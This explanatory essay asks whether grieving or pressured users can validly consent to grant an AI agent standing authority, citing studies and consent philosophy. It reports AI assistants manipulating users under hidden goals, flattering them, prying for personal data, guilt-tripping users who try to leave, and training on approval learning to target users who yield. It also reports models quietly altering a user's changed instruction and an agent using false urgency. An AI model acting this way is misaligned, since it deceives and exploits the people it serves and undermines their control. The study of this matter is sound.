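The most likely explanation is that these users got what they wanted, and any harm came later. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them with agreement, which is pleasant and hard to recognise as a fault. Similarly, someone dreading a difficult message will be glad to have it written for them. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

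Users gave below-average ratings where the transcript suggested that they had acted or made judgements against their own values. This is partly due to the method, because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, the pattern gives developers reason to be wary of treating satisfaction as a sign of valid consent. The widowed user may be truly grateful at 2 a.m. to have handed over the bills, but their opinion after reading the letters the assistant sent would be better evidence of whether their consent was valid.

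Potential for harm is also much more common than signs of it. In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs of an action against the user's values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached, and many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates probably miss many cases, since people who regret a message may never tell the assistant. But the researchers didn't follow up with users, so some apparent cases may not be real.

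A grieving person who asks Claude to write every difficult letter might end up acting against their values, or might be getting exactly the help they need. No one could tell which without knowing what the person wanted the letters to say.

In about a quarter of the study's conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. This matters for variant B because the safeguard of asking a sister or a friend for independent advice won't help users who have nobody to ask.

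### Experiments on financial and personal choices

Experiments can show whether the AI caused a change, which records of conversations can't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health.

In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one of the funds, while others read cards that also favoured one fund. Afterwards everyone divided the money again and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another,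 they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

Both versions of the chatbot were more likely than the cards to make people switch funds, and to make them risk their bonus. The manipulative version did not do detectably better than the other on either measure. In the policy studies, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of the replies from the other, but the two changed people's views about equally. In the health studies, only the manipulative version got more people to switch between two food supplements, and neither version made people detectably more willing to spend their bonus on one.

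The finance result suggests that a developer can't make a biased authority request safe just by deleting lines about the late spouse. An assistant that serves its provider's goal may sway people through polite conversation. Much of that may be ordinary persuasion, which leaves consent valid if the reasons are true. But people who don't know about the goal can't discount what the assistant tells them.

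Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones, all based on GPT-4o. In each scenario, participants rated four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One financial scenario was choosing a fitness tracker, and the bad options were a probable scam, an overpriced model and one with a costly subscription. One emotional scenario was a conflict with a close friend.

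People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases with the manipulative assistants. With the neutral assistant, the figure is 28% in the paper's results but 36% in its abstract. In the emotional cases, people switched about 42% of the time with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. An assistant given a list of psychological tactics was no more effective than one given only a hidden goal, although the researchers had told both to consider weaknesses in the user's personality.

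Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, some sign of a hidden motive was mentioned by 13% of people who talked to the simpler assistant and 29% who talked to the one with the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned one. If that holds outside the laboratory, someone confiding in an assistant about a death is less likely to suspect it of a hidden motive than someone asking it about a purchase.

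Neither experiment measured distress. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health problem, for good ethical reasons, and all the choices were hypothetical. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, but this doesn't show how bereaved people would respond. The studies show that people can be vulnerable to a persuasive assistant even when they are not in distress.

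### Warm requests and difficult goodbyes

An agent that asks for access to an inbox is asking for personal information as well as authority. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), 502 people each chatted with one of twelve chatbots, built from three open models and four sets of instructions. Some chatbots asked for personal details at every turn. Some first did what the user wanted and then asked. Others also offered sympathy, shared stories about other people and promised confidentiality. The rest were ordinary chatbots, used for comparison.

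All three kinds of prying chatbot collected much more personal information than the ordinary one. The blunt and the helpful ones collected the most, but people found them intrusive and often gave false answers. The sympathetic ones collected less, but people trusted them as much as the ordinary chatbot and reported lying to them about as rarely. More than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot disclosed something. When the researchers instead offered a form before the chat, only 24% did.

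The comparison with the form supports moving an authority request out of the conversation and onto a separate screen, but it is an imperfect test because participants were asked once on the form and repeatedly by the chatbots. The result for the sympathetic chatbots is more troubling for variant B, because participants felt safe with software built to extract information from them. Similarly, the widowed user's trust in the assistant is weak evidence that its request is safe.

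*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps such as Replika respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user and said goodbye 200 times on each of six popular apps. Five of the apps together replied manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the message. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

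They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. They sent an average of 3.60 when the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, and 0.93 when it said that it existed only for them and begged them to stay.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply. People didn't stay out of enjoyment, and guilt had no detectable effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 43% of people replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot or promising to come back. Three-quarters also repeated that they were leaving. People are evidently polite to software, but here politeness delayed their leaving,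 which is much less than agreeing to let the software manage their money.

In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so this kind of influence doesn't require attachment. But both periods are far shorter than the widowed user's months of confiding, so the experiment doesn't test whether attachment makes pressure more effective. In a separate test, people who read that reply were no more inclined to give up the app or criticise it than people who read a neutral one, so a company that waits for complaints might never learn that the tactic is working.

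### How training on approval could target people who yield

Nobody has to write a manipulative line for an assistant to learn one. Developers often train models partly on human preferences, and some have considered using the thumbs that ordinary users give. The danger can arise as follows:

1. The model tries different replies. Some present a request neutrally, and others press the user to agree.
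2. Users approve or disapprove, and training makes the approved replies more likely.
3. Most users dislike pressure, so pressing everyone lowers the model's score. But a few users respond to pressure with approval.
4. If those few users write differently, perhaps by mentioning loneliness or asking to be told what to do, the model can learn to press when it meets such messages and behave well otherwise.

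A made-up example shows why training can favour a model that pressures only the users who yield. Suppose that 2% of users yield to pressure, and that a neutral reply wins approval from 60% of them and 60% of everyone else. Pressure raises approval to 90% in the yielding group but lowers it to 20% among everyone else. A model that pressures everyone then gets 21.4% approval overall, and one that pressures nobody gets 60%. One that pressures only the yielding group gets 60.6%, so training slightly favours it. A developer who looks at the average would see hardly any change, and a tester outside the yielding group would see a well-behaved assistant.

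In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models were trained on feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. Because designers determine what simulated users approve of, the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often real people would reward it.

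Later research has found some of the same conditions among real people. In the ratings of Claude conversations, users often approved of replies that may be bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live chat experiment in which a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer that rewarded an AI for gaining users' trust or repeat use would therefore also reward flattery.

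Evidence about current training is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the share that were disempowering. Anthropic also reports that flattery has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

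None of this shows that any company's agent has learned to press grieving users for access. The risk would be most direct if a developer counted each tap on "Allow" as a success in training, because the users who tap it most readily would then shape how the agent learns to ask.

### When the user changes their mind

A relationship with an assistant can also matter after consent, when the user wants to narrow or end the assistant's standing authority. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) examined cases where a user's new instruction conflicts with what an assistant has learned about them.

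Yang first tested six models in a business scenario. Over ten rounds of conversation, a simulated executive discussed having removed a senior employee, then asked for a letter that reversed the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to take the employee back. With no earlier conversation, the five models tested wrote the requested letter all 130 times. After the conversation, the six models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Some of the letters included changes the executive hadn't requested, such as added apologies.

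In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. Another 36 contained an email with a different message, such as that the company was only pausing its plan to go public.

Yang then studied how people respond to such behaviour. In an online experiment, 360 American adults worked with an assistant on a letter supporting an investment in a start-up. After another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply followed one of six scripts:

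| The assistant's reply | Sent the cancellation | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
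| Openly opposed acting at once | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The last result is the most worrying for someone who lets an agent write letters. Three-quarters of people sent a letter that didn't do what they had asked, even though the text was on the screen. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question them than the one that had simply obeyed. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 later said they wanted a suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only afterwards, so it's unclear whether the 34 had changed their minds before sending the letter or adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done.

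Participants' intentions were unsteady even when the assistant obeyed, with 43% ending up preferring suspension. Some of those who sent nothing after the assistant questioned them may therefore have reconsidered for good reasons, and asking "are you sure?" about a large decision can help the user. The money was also imaginary, and participants could not edit the letter themselves.

Every participant in the experiment had the same short, scripted history with the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that a relationship made people more compliant. Citing that history when questioning a decision had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision without it. The tests of the models are better evidence that history matters, but there it changed the models' behaviour, not people's. The risk for the widowed user is that, after months of being told how much they dread the bills,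 an assistant might treat a new instruction, such as "stop writing to creditors", as a passing mood.

Yang also collected 118 public reports about assistants and companions. In one, a user put off deleting some AI companions after the companions cried and begged. We can't tell from one anecdote how common this is, but someone who can't bring themselves to delete a companion may also find it hard to take away its permissions.

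### What nobody has tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have had an AI agent ask distressed or dependent users for wider permissions. The Claude conversations include many people in distress, but no requests for authority. The experiments on manipulation and disclosure did not select people for distress, and they pressured them to make a choice or reveal a fact about themselves rather than grant permissions.

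The permission studies by Yan and by Wu and colleagues come closest to testing the request itself. But neither was designed to recruit distressed people, and neither gave participants a relationship with the assistant comparable to variant B. Yan also told participants to treat the job as supervising a new assistant, which probably made them more watchful than someone talking to a trusted confidant.

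Reports of real failures don't fill the gap. Wang and colleagues found that these reports rarely record approval requirements consistently, and argue that neither the reports nor standard tests of agents capture the interaction in which the failures happen. If a bereaved person regretted giving an agent authority, the reports might record only that the agent sent a bad letter.

An assistant with a hidden goal can influence people who report no health problems, so it is reasonable to infer that it could also influence some widowed users' decisions about money. The size of the effect is unknown, and so is how grief would change it. Distress might make some people refuse more often because they can't face another decision. Attachment to the assistant could make a request harder to refuse, or it could make a sudden request for money seem out of character and make the user wary.

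Researchers could test this without risking anyone's savings by giving recently bereaved volunteers and a comparison group the same simulated bank account. An assistant would ask honestly for permission to pay one bill and for standing authority. Half the participants would get the request during a conversation and half on a separate screen. The next day, the researchers would ask everyone what they had allowed and whether they still wanted it. Testing variant B would require volunteers who already confide in an assistant, because no laboratory session can reproduce months of nightly conversation.

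## What if the pressure comes from someone or something other than the agent?

A user can agree under pressure even when the assistant is honest. In every variant of the case, the widowed user is under pressure from the overdraft, and in variant C she is also under pressure from a relative. Most philosophers think that hardship and threats affect consent quite differently, even when they leave a person with equally few options.

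### Desperate circumstances

Suppose a patient will die of cancer without surgery, and no other treatment exists. Steel and Wendler (2022) point out in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* that the patient may feel they have no acceptable alternative and very little control. Yet the patient can consent, and the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating. Voluntariness therefore can't simply mean having good alternatives or feeling in control.

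Coercing someone means threatening something they are entitled to. A patient who needs surgery to survive cancer isn't being coerced, because nobody has a right to survive cancer without surgery. In Steel and Wendler's example, a charity worker who refuses to serve an eligible person a government-funded meal unless they bring a bottle of wine is coercing them, because that person has a right to the meal. Inviting an acquaintance to dinner on the same condition isn't coercion, because the acquaintance has no right to the dinner.

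The validity of consent can depend on where a hardship came from, even when the person's options are the same either way. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* acknowledges that this may seem odd, but contrasts the cancer patient with someone whom an assailant threatens to kill unless they "donate" a kidney to his sister. Both must have an operation or die, but only in the second case has another person removed the alternatives.

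The overdraft is like the cancer in this respect, but it may still frighten the widowed user so much that they can't understand or weigh the request.

### Consent during a heart attack or before surgery

In *Emergency Consent*, Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019) interviewed 176 people who had decided whether a patient having a heart attack or stroke would join a clinical trial. The heart attack patients had decided for themselves, while most of the stroke group had decided for someone else. Of those who remembered enough to answer, over 90% said they could have declined, and fewer than 10% said they had felt pressured.

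Their recall of the trials was much worse. At first, 44% of the heart attack patients didn't remember being in a study at all. Of the rest, only 6% mentioned unprompted that the study had compared treatments. The interviews took place an average of two to three years after enrolment, so some patients may have understood the trial and later forgotten it, although people interviewed sooner didn't remember noticeably more. Evidence from the time of consent also suggests poor understanding. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* cites two heart attack trials in which only 19% and 28% of participants had read the information sheet.

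Most patients still want to be asked. In *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, Olsson, Ring and colleagues (2020) surveyed 414 Swedish patients a week after a heart attack. They found that 94% remembered the invitation to join a study, 68% wanted doctors to consult them before including them, and only 5% would have preferred to be told afterwards.

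These surveys mostly reached people who had agreed to take part, and those who refused may have felt differently. Olsson and colleagues cite an earlier heart attack trial in which 61% of people who declined thought they had too little time to consider, compared with 25% of those who agreed.

Studies of surgical patients also suggest that few feel pressured to join research. In *Consent for Anesthesia Clinical Trials on the Day*, at most 3% of patients who joined a low-risk trial on the day of their operation felt pressured, and at most 8% felt obliged. This survey, too, included only people who had agreed to join the trial.

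*Protocol Understanding and Anxiety in Perioperative Clinical Trial Patients Approached for Consent* (Chludzinski, Irani and colleagues, 2013) compared patients invited into a riskier trial on the day of surgery with patients invited earlier. The same-day group understood the trial about as well and felt no more obliged to join, but only 31% agreed, compared with 59% of those invited earlier. The researchers didn't assign patients to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. According to the University of Toronto's *Coercion in Same-Day Research Consent*, a randomised study with 114 patients has finished, but its results don't seem to have appeared.

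The lower agreement rate suggests that people under stress don't automatically say yes. But patients who decline a trial still get ordinary treatment, so the widowed user is in a comparable position only if they can refuse standing authority and still have tonight's bill paid. The studies also give more reason to trust a stressed person's sense that they are choosing freely than their understanding of a complicated request. They provide little evidence about pressure from a relative.

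### Threats from a third person

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that a threat can invalidate consent no matter who makes it. A powerful threat gives the person making it control over someone else's decision. In one of Millum's cases, a coercer threatens to beat up a victim unless she gives $500 to a man who knows nothing about the threat. Once she is safe, she asks for the money back. The man has done nothing wrong, but he ought to return it because she never validly gave it to him.

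On this view, two kinds of threat leave consent valid. Some are too weak to control the decision, as when a 16-year-old joins a study because his mother will be annoyed if he doesn't. Others are legitimate. Millum describes a blind, severely depressed man who is terrified of electroconvulsive therapy. His family will stop caring for him at home unless he has it. If they are entitled to stop, his consent may still be valid.

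Invalid consent doesn't always mean that the person who receives it must refuse to act. Suppose someone will beat up a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't otherwise stop the beating, and she asks him to go ahead. Millum thinks her consent is invalid but that the tattooist may proceed, because tattooing her is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one they would reach if each took the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. If he could easily do something else that she would prefer, he must not tattoo her.

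*Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* (Kiener, 2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same case, that the victim's consent to the tattoo was valid. Kiener argues that the tattooist owes her no apology and she has no reason to resent him, so he hasn't wronged her, as he would have if her consent had been invalid. For Kiener, a third party's threat invalidates consent only if the person receiving consent helps make the threat, exploits it to get something extra, or denies the victim a way out that wouldn't burden anyone too much.

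The recipient's knowledge also matters. The philosopher David Owens holds that a third party's threat can't invalidate consent if the recipient neither made it nor knew about it. Kiener objects, citing the case of a surgeon who should have noticed that an uncle was forcing a patient to donate a kidney. If the surgeon had seen the patient alone, he could have declared her an incompatible donor without telling the family why. Kiener thinks the surgeon's carelessness makes her consent invalid.

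Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, take a position between Millum and Kiener. They argue that consent under a severe threat is at most partly valid, so it weakens the recipient's duty not to act but doesn't remove it. The recipient also needs a compelling reason to act, such as saving the victim's life, and still wrongs the victim to some extent by acting.

In the widowed user's case, the recipient of consent is the company that runs the assistant. If a relative has coerced the user with a severe and illegitimate threat, the four views have these implications:

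| View | The company couldn't have known | The company should have noticed | The company knew and had an easy alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millum | Invalid, but the company is blameless | Invalid | Invalid, and it may not act |
| Owens | Valid | Valid | Probably invalid |
| Kiener | Probably valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | At most partly valid | At most partly valid | At most partly valid, and it may not act |

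One of Kiener's own examples is a problem for his view. Someone receives a stranger's bank login and a video of the stranger writing it down at gunpoint. The stranger has since escaped, and the recipient can't contact them. Using the login would clearly be wrong. Kiener prefers to explain this by saying that the stranger's consent is valid or indeterminate until the recipient logs in, and then becomes invalid. This explanation is awkward for standing authority, which an agent may not use for weeks. Millum can say more simply that the stranger never gave valid consent.

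Millum's view is also more useful after an innocent mistake. If the user was coerced into agreeing and the company moved money with no reason to doubt the consent, the user should still be able to ask for help getting it back.

English law expects some recipients to look out for pressure from others. In many of the cases in *Etridge*, a wife said her husband had pressed her to give a bank a guarantee. The House of Lords held that a wife's offer to guarantee her husband's debts is enough to put a bank on inquiry. The bank should then normally get confirmation from a solicitor who has explained the documents to her without her husband present.

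A threat can also lead to valid consent. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) gives the example of a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened to beat him up. He still owes the bodyguard the agreed fee. Similarly, if a debt collector's illegal threats lead the widowed user to authorise the assistant to write a complaint, the threats don't invalidate the consent, because the collector wanted money and never demanded that the user authorise an assistant.

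Enoch's explanation is that people consent to one thing rather than another. In variant C, a user might prefer granting authority over facing the relative's anger, but not over leaving things as they were. Tapping "Allow" doesn't show which comparison the user was making.

### Employers, partners and relatives

When an employer tells a worker to connect an agent, whether the pressure is legitimate depends largely on which account the agent will reach. An employer is usually entitled to decide what software runs on a work calendar but has no similar claim to a personal inbox, so threatening to dismiss a worker for refusing access to that inbox is probably both controlling and illegitimate. Many cases will fall between the two, such as an agent on the worker's own phone that reads both work and private messages.

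*Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, a paper about insurers seeking customers' data, describes two extreme views. One would treat every request for data as coercive if a benefit depends on it. The other would treat people as free whenever they could refuse without significant harm. The second view does little to justify an employer's demand, since losing a job is a significant harm. But harm alone doesn't settle whether a demand is coercive. In Millum's example, a woman tells her boyfriend she will leave unless he pays rent. Losing her might be worse for him than a broken nose, but she is entitled to leave. Similarly, the question for the employer is whether it is entitled to make the job depend on this access.

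The employer may not be a third party, because Kiener doesn't count anyone who collaborates with the recipient of consent as one. If the company sells its agent to the employer and sends the employer reports from workers' inboxes, the two are working together, and the case becomes ordinary coercion by the side that wants the access.

Pressure can also come from a partner who demands access to someone's accounts. If the agent would forward messages or bank balances to the partner, the partner gains the power. A threat of violence plainly invalidates the consent. A threat to end the relationship is harder to judge, because people are generally free to leave. Millum notes that some theorists think it can be wrong to threaten to do something one has a right to do. Even without a threat, months of monitoring and isolation could amount to undue influence.

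In variant C, suppose the relative is an adult son who lives with the user and wants the assistant to take over the money. He might say any of these things:

- "Just say yes, I'm sick of hearing about it." A rested adult could be expected to resist this. Someone three weeks bereaved may not be able to, and the Court of Appeal in *Re T* recognised that tired people resist pressure less well.
- "Say yes or I'll stop driving you to the hospital." On Millum's account, the consent may be valid if the son is free to stop, but a son on whom his parent depends may not be.
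- "Say yes or I'll take your car." The car belongs to the user. If losing it would be serious enough to control the decision, the consent is invalid.

### After the agent has read the messages

Unlike a doctor, who may never learn what a family said at home, the widowed user's assistant can already read email, so it may process the son's threat about the car while looking for a bill. It is unsettled whether a company "knows" what only its software has read. That question matters less on Kiener's view, because careless ignorance is enough to make consent invalid. If the assistant can find an electricity bill in an inbox, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the assistant to detect an explicit threat in the next message.

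A single message may still give a misleading impression of pressure. In a Nigerian study that Millum discusses, 47% of the married women from one town said they had asked their husbands' permission before joining. In interviews in Ghana, one woman described what may have been coercion, while another said she made the decision herself and her husband couldn't force her. Someone who writes "I'll ask my son" may only want his opinion. The user may also have intended to hand over the bills before the son said anything, and Millum thinks people can't be coerced into doing what they already meant to do.

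Millum argues that suspicion gives the recipient a duty to find out more, but warns that investigating can endanger the victim. If the son also uses the user's tablet, the assistant could endanger the user by displaying a question about him there, or a notice that the user has refused the request or revoked the assistant's authority.

What an AI company would lose by not relying on coerced consent rarely justifies relying on it. Millum would let someone who needs a bicycle buy one from a coerced seller, because the buyer can't afford to give her the money and get nothing for it. An AI company normally loses very little by leaving broader authority unused. The assistant can pay the $180 electricity bill with a one-off approval, if the user wants that payment, and do nothing more.

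Bajaj and Tomlin's work suggests distinguishing a son who demands only that the user tap "Allow" from one who will check whether money has moved. In the first case, the tap satisfies him and the assistant has no reason to act on it. In the second, doing nothing could expose the user to the threat, so the company needs to learn privately what the user would prefer. Millum's reasoning might permit a small transfer that the user asks for as the least bad option. It wouldn't permit the assistant to start writing to creditors, because that wouldn't help the user keep the car.

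### Protecting adults who have capacity

English courts can sometimes act directly against the person applying the pressure. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a local authority alleged that a man in his fifties was bullying the elderly parents he lived with. It said he restricted their visitors, pressed his father to transfer the house to him and wanted his mother moved into a care home. The court treated the parents as having mental capacity, so it could not make decisions for them under the Mental Capacity Act.

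The son argued that the Act had left the High Court no other power to step in. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the High Court's older power to protect vulnerable adults survives for people who have capacity but can't choose freely because of constraint, coercion or undue influence. The judges had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

This power is mainly meant to let people make their own decisions without the pressure. For example, a court can order a son to stop threatening his parents and leave them to decide what happens to the house. By analogy, the user in variant C could pass every test of capacity and still not give valid consent. But a court can hear evidence from both sides and restrain the son. A company has only part of the evidence, usually some messages, and can directly control only its own use of the authority.

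### Using a hardship and making it worse

Someone who asks for consent may be responding to a hardship they did not cause. Enoch compares a drug company that sells a patient a life-saving medicine with a thief who steals the patient's medicine and sells it back. The patient pays to stay alive in both cases, but the thief is selling something the patient was already entitled to. An assistant that offers to pay a bill during an overdraft is more like the drug company. If the assistant had caused the overdraft by paying the wrong person, the company that runs it would owe the user a fix. Offering that fix only in exchange for broader authority would resemble the thief's offer, even if the original payment was an honest mistake.

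Asking for too much can also invalidate part of an agreement. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discusses a stranded driver who agrees to pay an extortionate fee for a tow. The driver may validly permit the tow without owing the full fee. Similarly, if the company used the overdraft to obtain the power to write to creditors, which tonight's payment didn't require, the widowed user's consent might be valid for the payment but not for that power.

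A company can make a hardship worse by delaying a warning. Suppose the assistant could see on Monday that Friday's bill would overdraw the account. If it waited until 2 a.m. on Friday to tell the user, because frightened users accept more requests, the company would be responsible for much of the time pressure, though not for the shortage of money. If the assistant simply failed to notice the problem, the user would have just as little time, but the company's fault would be carelessness.

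False urgency exaggerates the hardship. Suppose the electricity company charges its late fee at 5 p.m. the next day, but the assistant writes, "You need to approve this in the next ten minutes." This misinforms the user about an important alternative, waiting until morning to decide, and discourages them from calling anyone who might advise against the request. If the user agreed because they believed the deadline, the consent is probably invalid, even if the assistant had only misread the bill.

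A true deadline can also mislead if the assistant attaches it to the wrong decision. "Your electricity bill is due at 5 p.m. Allow me to manage your accounts?" contains no false statement, but it suggests that the user must make both decisions today. A more accurate message would give the deadline for the $180 payment and say that the user can decide about wider authority at any time or not at all.

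## Should the agent try to judge whether its user can consent?

A surgeon who found a patient sobbing and confused would find out what was wrong before asking for consent and, if the operation could wait, come back later. The widowed user's assistant may have just as much evidence of distress. It can read the emails to the funeral director, and the user may have told it at 1:50 a.m. that they can't think straight. If it asks for standing authority ten minutes later, its developer resembles a surgeon who noticed the patient's distress and asked for consent anyway.

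The case for checking rests partly on what the company should have known. Kiener thinks that careless ignorance of a threat can invalidate consent, and under California's law on undue influence, it matters whether the influencer should have known that the victim was vulnerable. If the assistant uses the user's grief to choose a gentler tone, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have noticed the grief when the assistant asked for more power. Holding back the request also seems to do little harm, since the user keeps everything they had and can still approve the $180 payment.

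However, noticing distress is much easier than judging capacity. Even physicians agreed no better than chance when they relied on general impressions of a patient. The assistant's developer also has an interest in the answer, so if it assessed its own users, it could come to find them capable when they grant authority and confused when they revoke it, even if nobody planned this.

### How developers detect distress

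Developers already scan conversations for signs of crisis, mainly suicide and self-harm. On the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that reads active conversations and can trigger a banner listing helplines. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide and, according to Anthropic's safety protocol, people who want to help someone else. Anthropic's account of these safeguards includes scores for how well its late-2025 models responded, but no accuracy figure for the classifier.

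OpenAI also lets adults name someone it may alert, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If automated monitoring suggests a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation before any alert goes out, and the alert contains no chat transcript.

Outside these products, researchers have published some accuracy figures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it does not flag. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter made by the health company Verily with two general-purpose filters. The tests used 1,800 simulated messages from Verily and 794 from a collection by the chip maker NVIDIA.

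| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

Most of the researchers work for Verily, and Verily's own messages were an easy test for its filter. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit about the danger, while the non-crisis messages concerned matters such as appointments and insurance. Distinguishing "I want to kill myself" from a question about a bill is much easier than distinguishing a crisis from ordinary sadness. On NVIDIA's messages, the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven.

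Real conversations provide a better test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge flagged all six, along with five others. With so few cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the app's separate safety classifier didn't react.

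Recognising a crisis also doesn't guarantee the right response. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations to test 25 AI models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out a step the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to help. An assistant could likewise recognise the widowed user's grief, express sympathy, and ask for access to the savings account anyway.

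None of these tools tests whether someone can make a decision about money. Being suicidal doesn't necessarily stop a person from understanding a payment, and people can fail to understand one without ever having mentioned distress.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dataconomy (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, which would mean about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

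OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers considerably, and it didn't update them when it announced new safeguards in May 2026. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, from December 2025, is slightly more recent than OpenAI's numbers and found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. That rate is higher than any of OpenAI's, but it counts conversations and uses a broader definition, so it doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off.

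### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agent has 300,000 interactions and the user is severely vulnerable in one of every 300. That makes 1,000 vulnerable cases and 299,000 others. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, figures chosen only for illustration:

1. It flags 90% of the 1,000 vulnerable cases, which is 900, and misses 100.
2. It wrongly flags 5% of the 299,000 others, which is 14,950.
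3. It therefore raises 15,850 flags, and 900 of them, or about 5.7%, are right.

A better detector helps, but it matters a great deal which kind of accuracy improves:

| Assumed accuracy | Vulnerable cases flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 900 | 14,950 | 5.7% |
| 99% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 990 | 14,950 | 6.2% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 900 | 2,990 | 23.1% |
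| 99% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 990 | 299 | 76.8% |
| Verily's filter, as on its own messages | 990 | 2,392 | 29.3% |
| Verily's filter, as on NVIDIA's messages | 982 | 42,159 | 2.3% |

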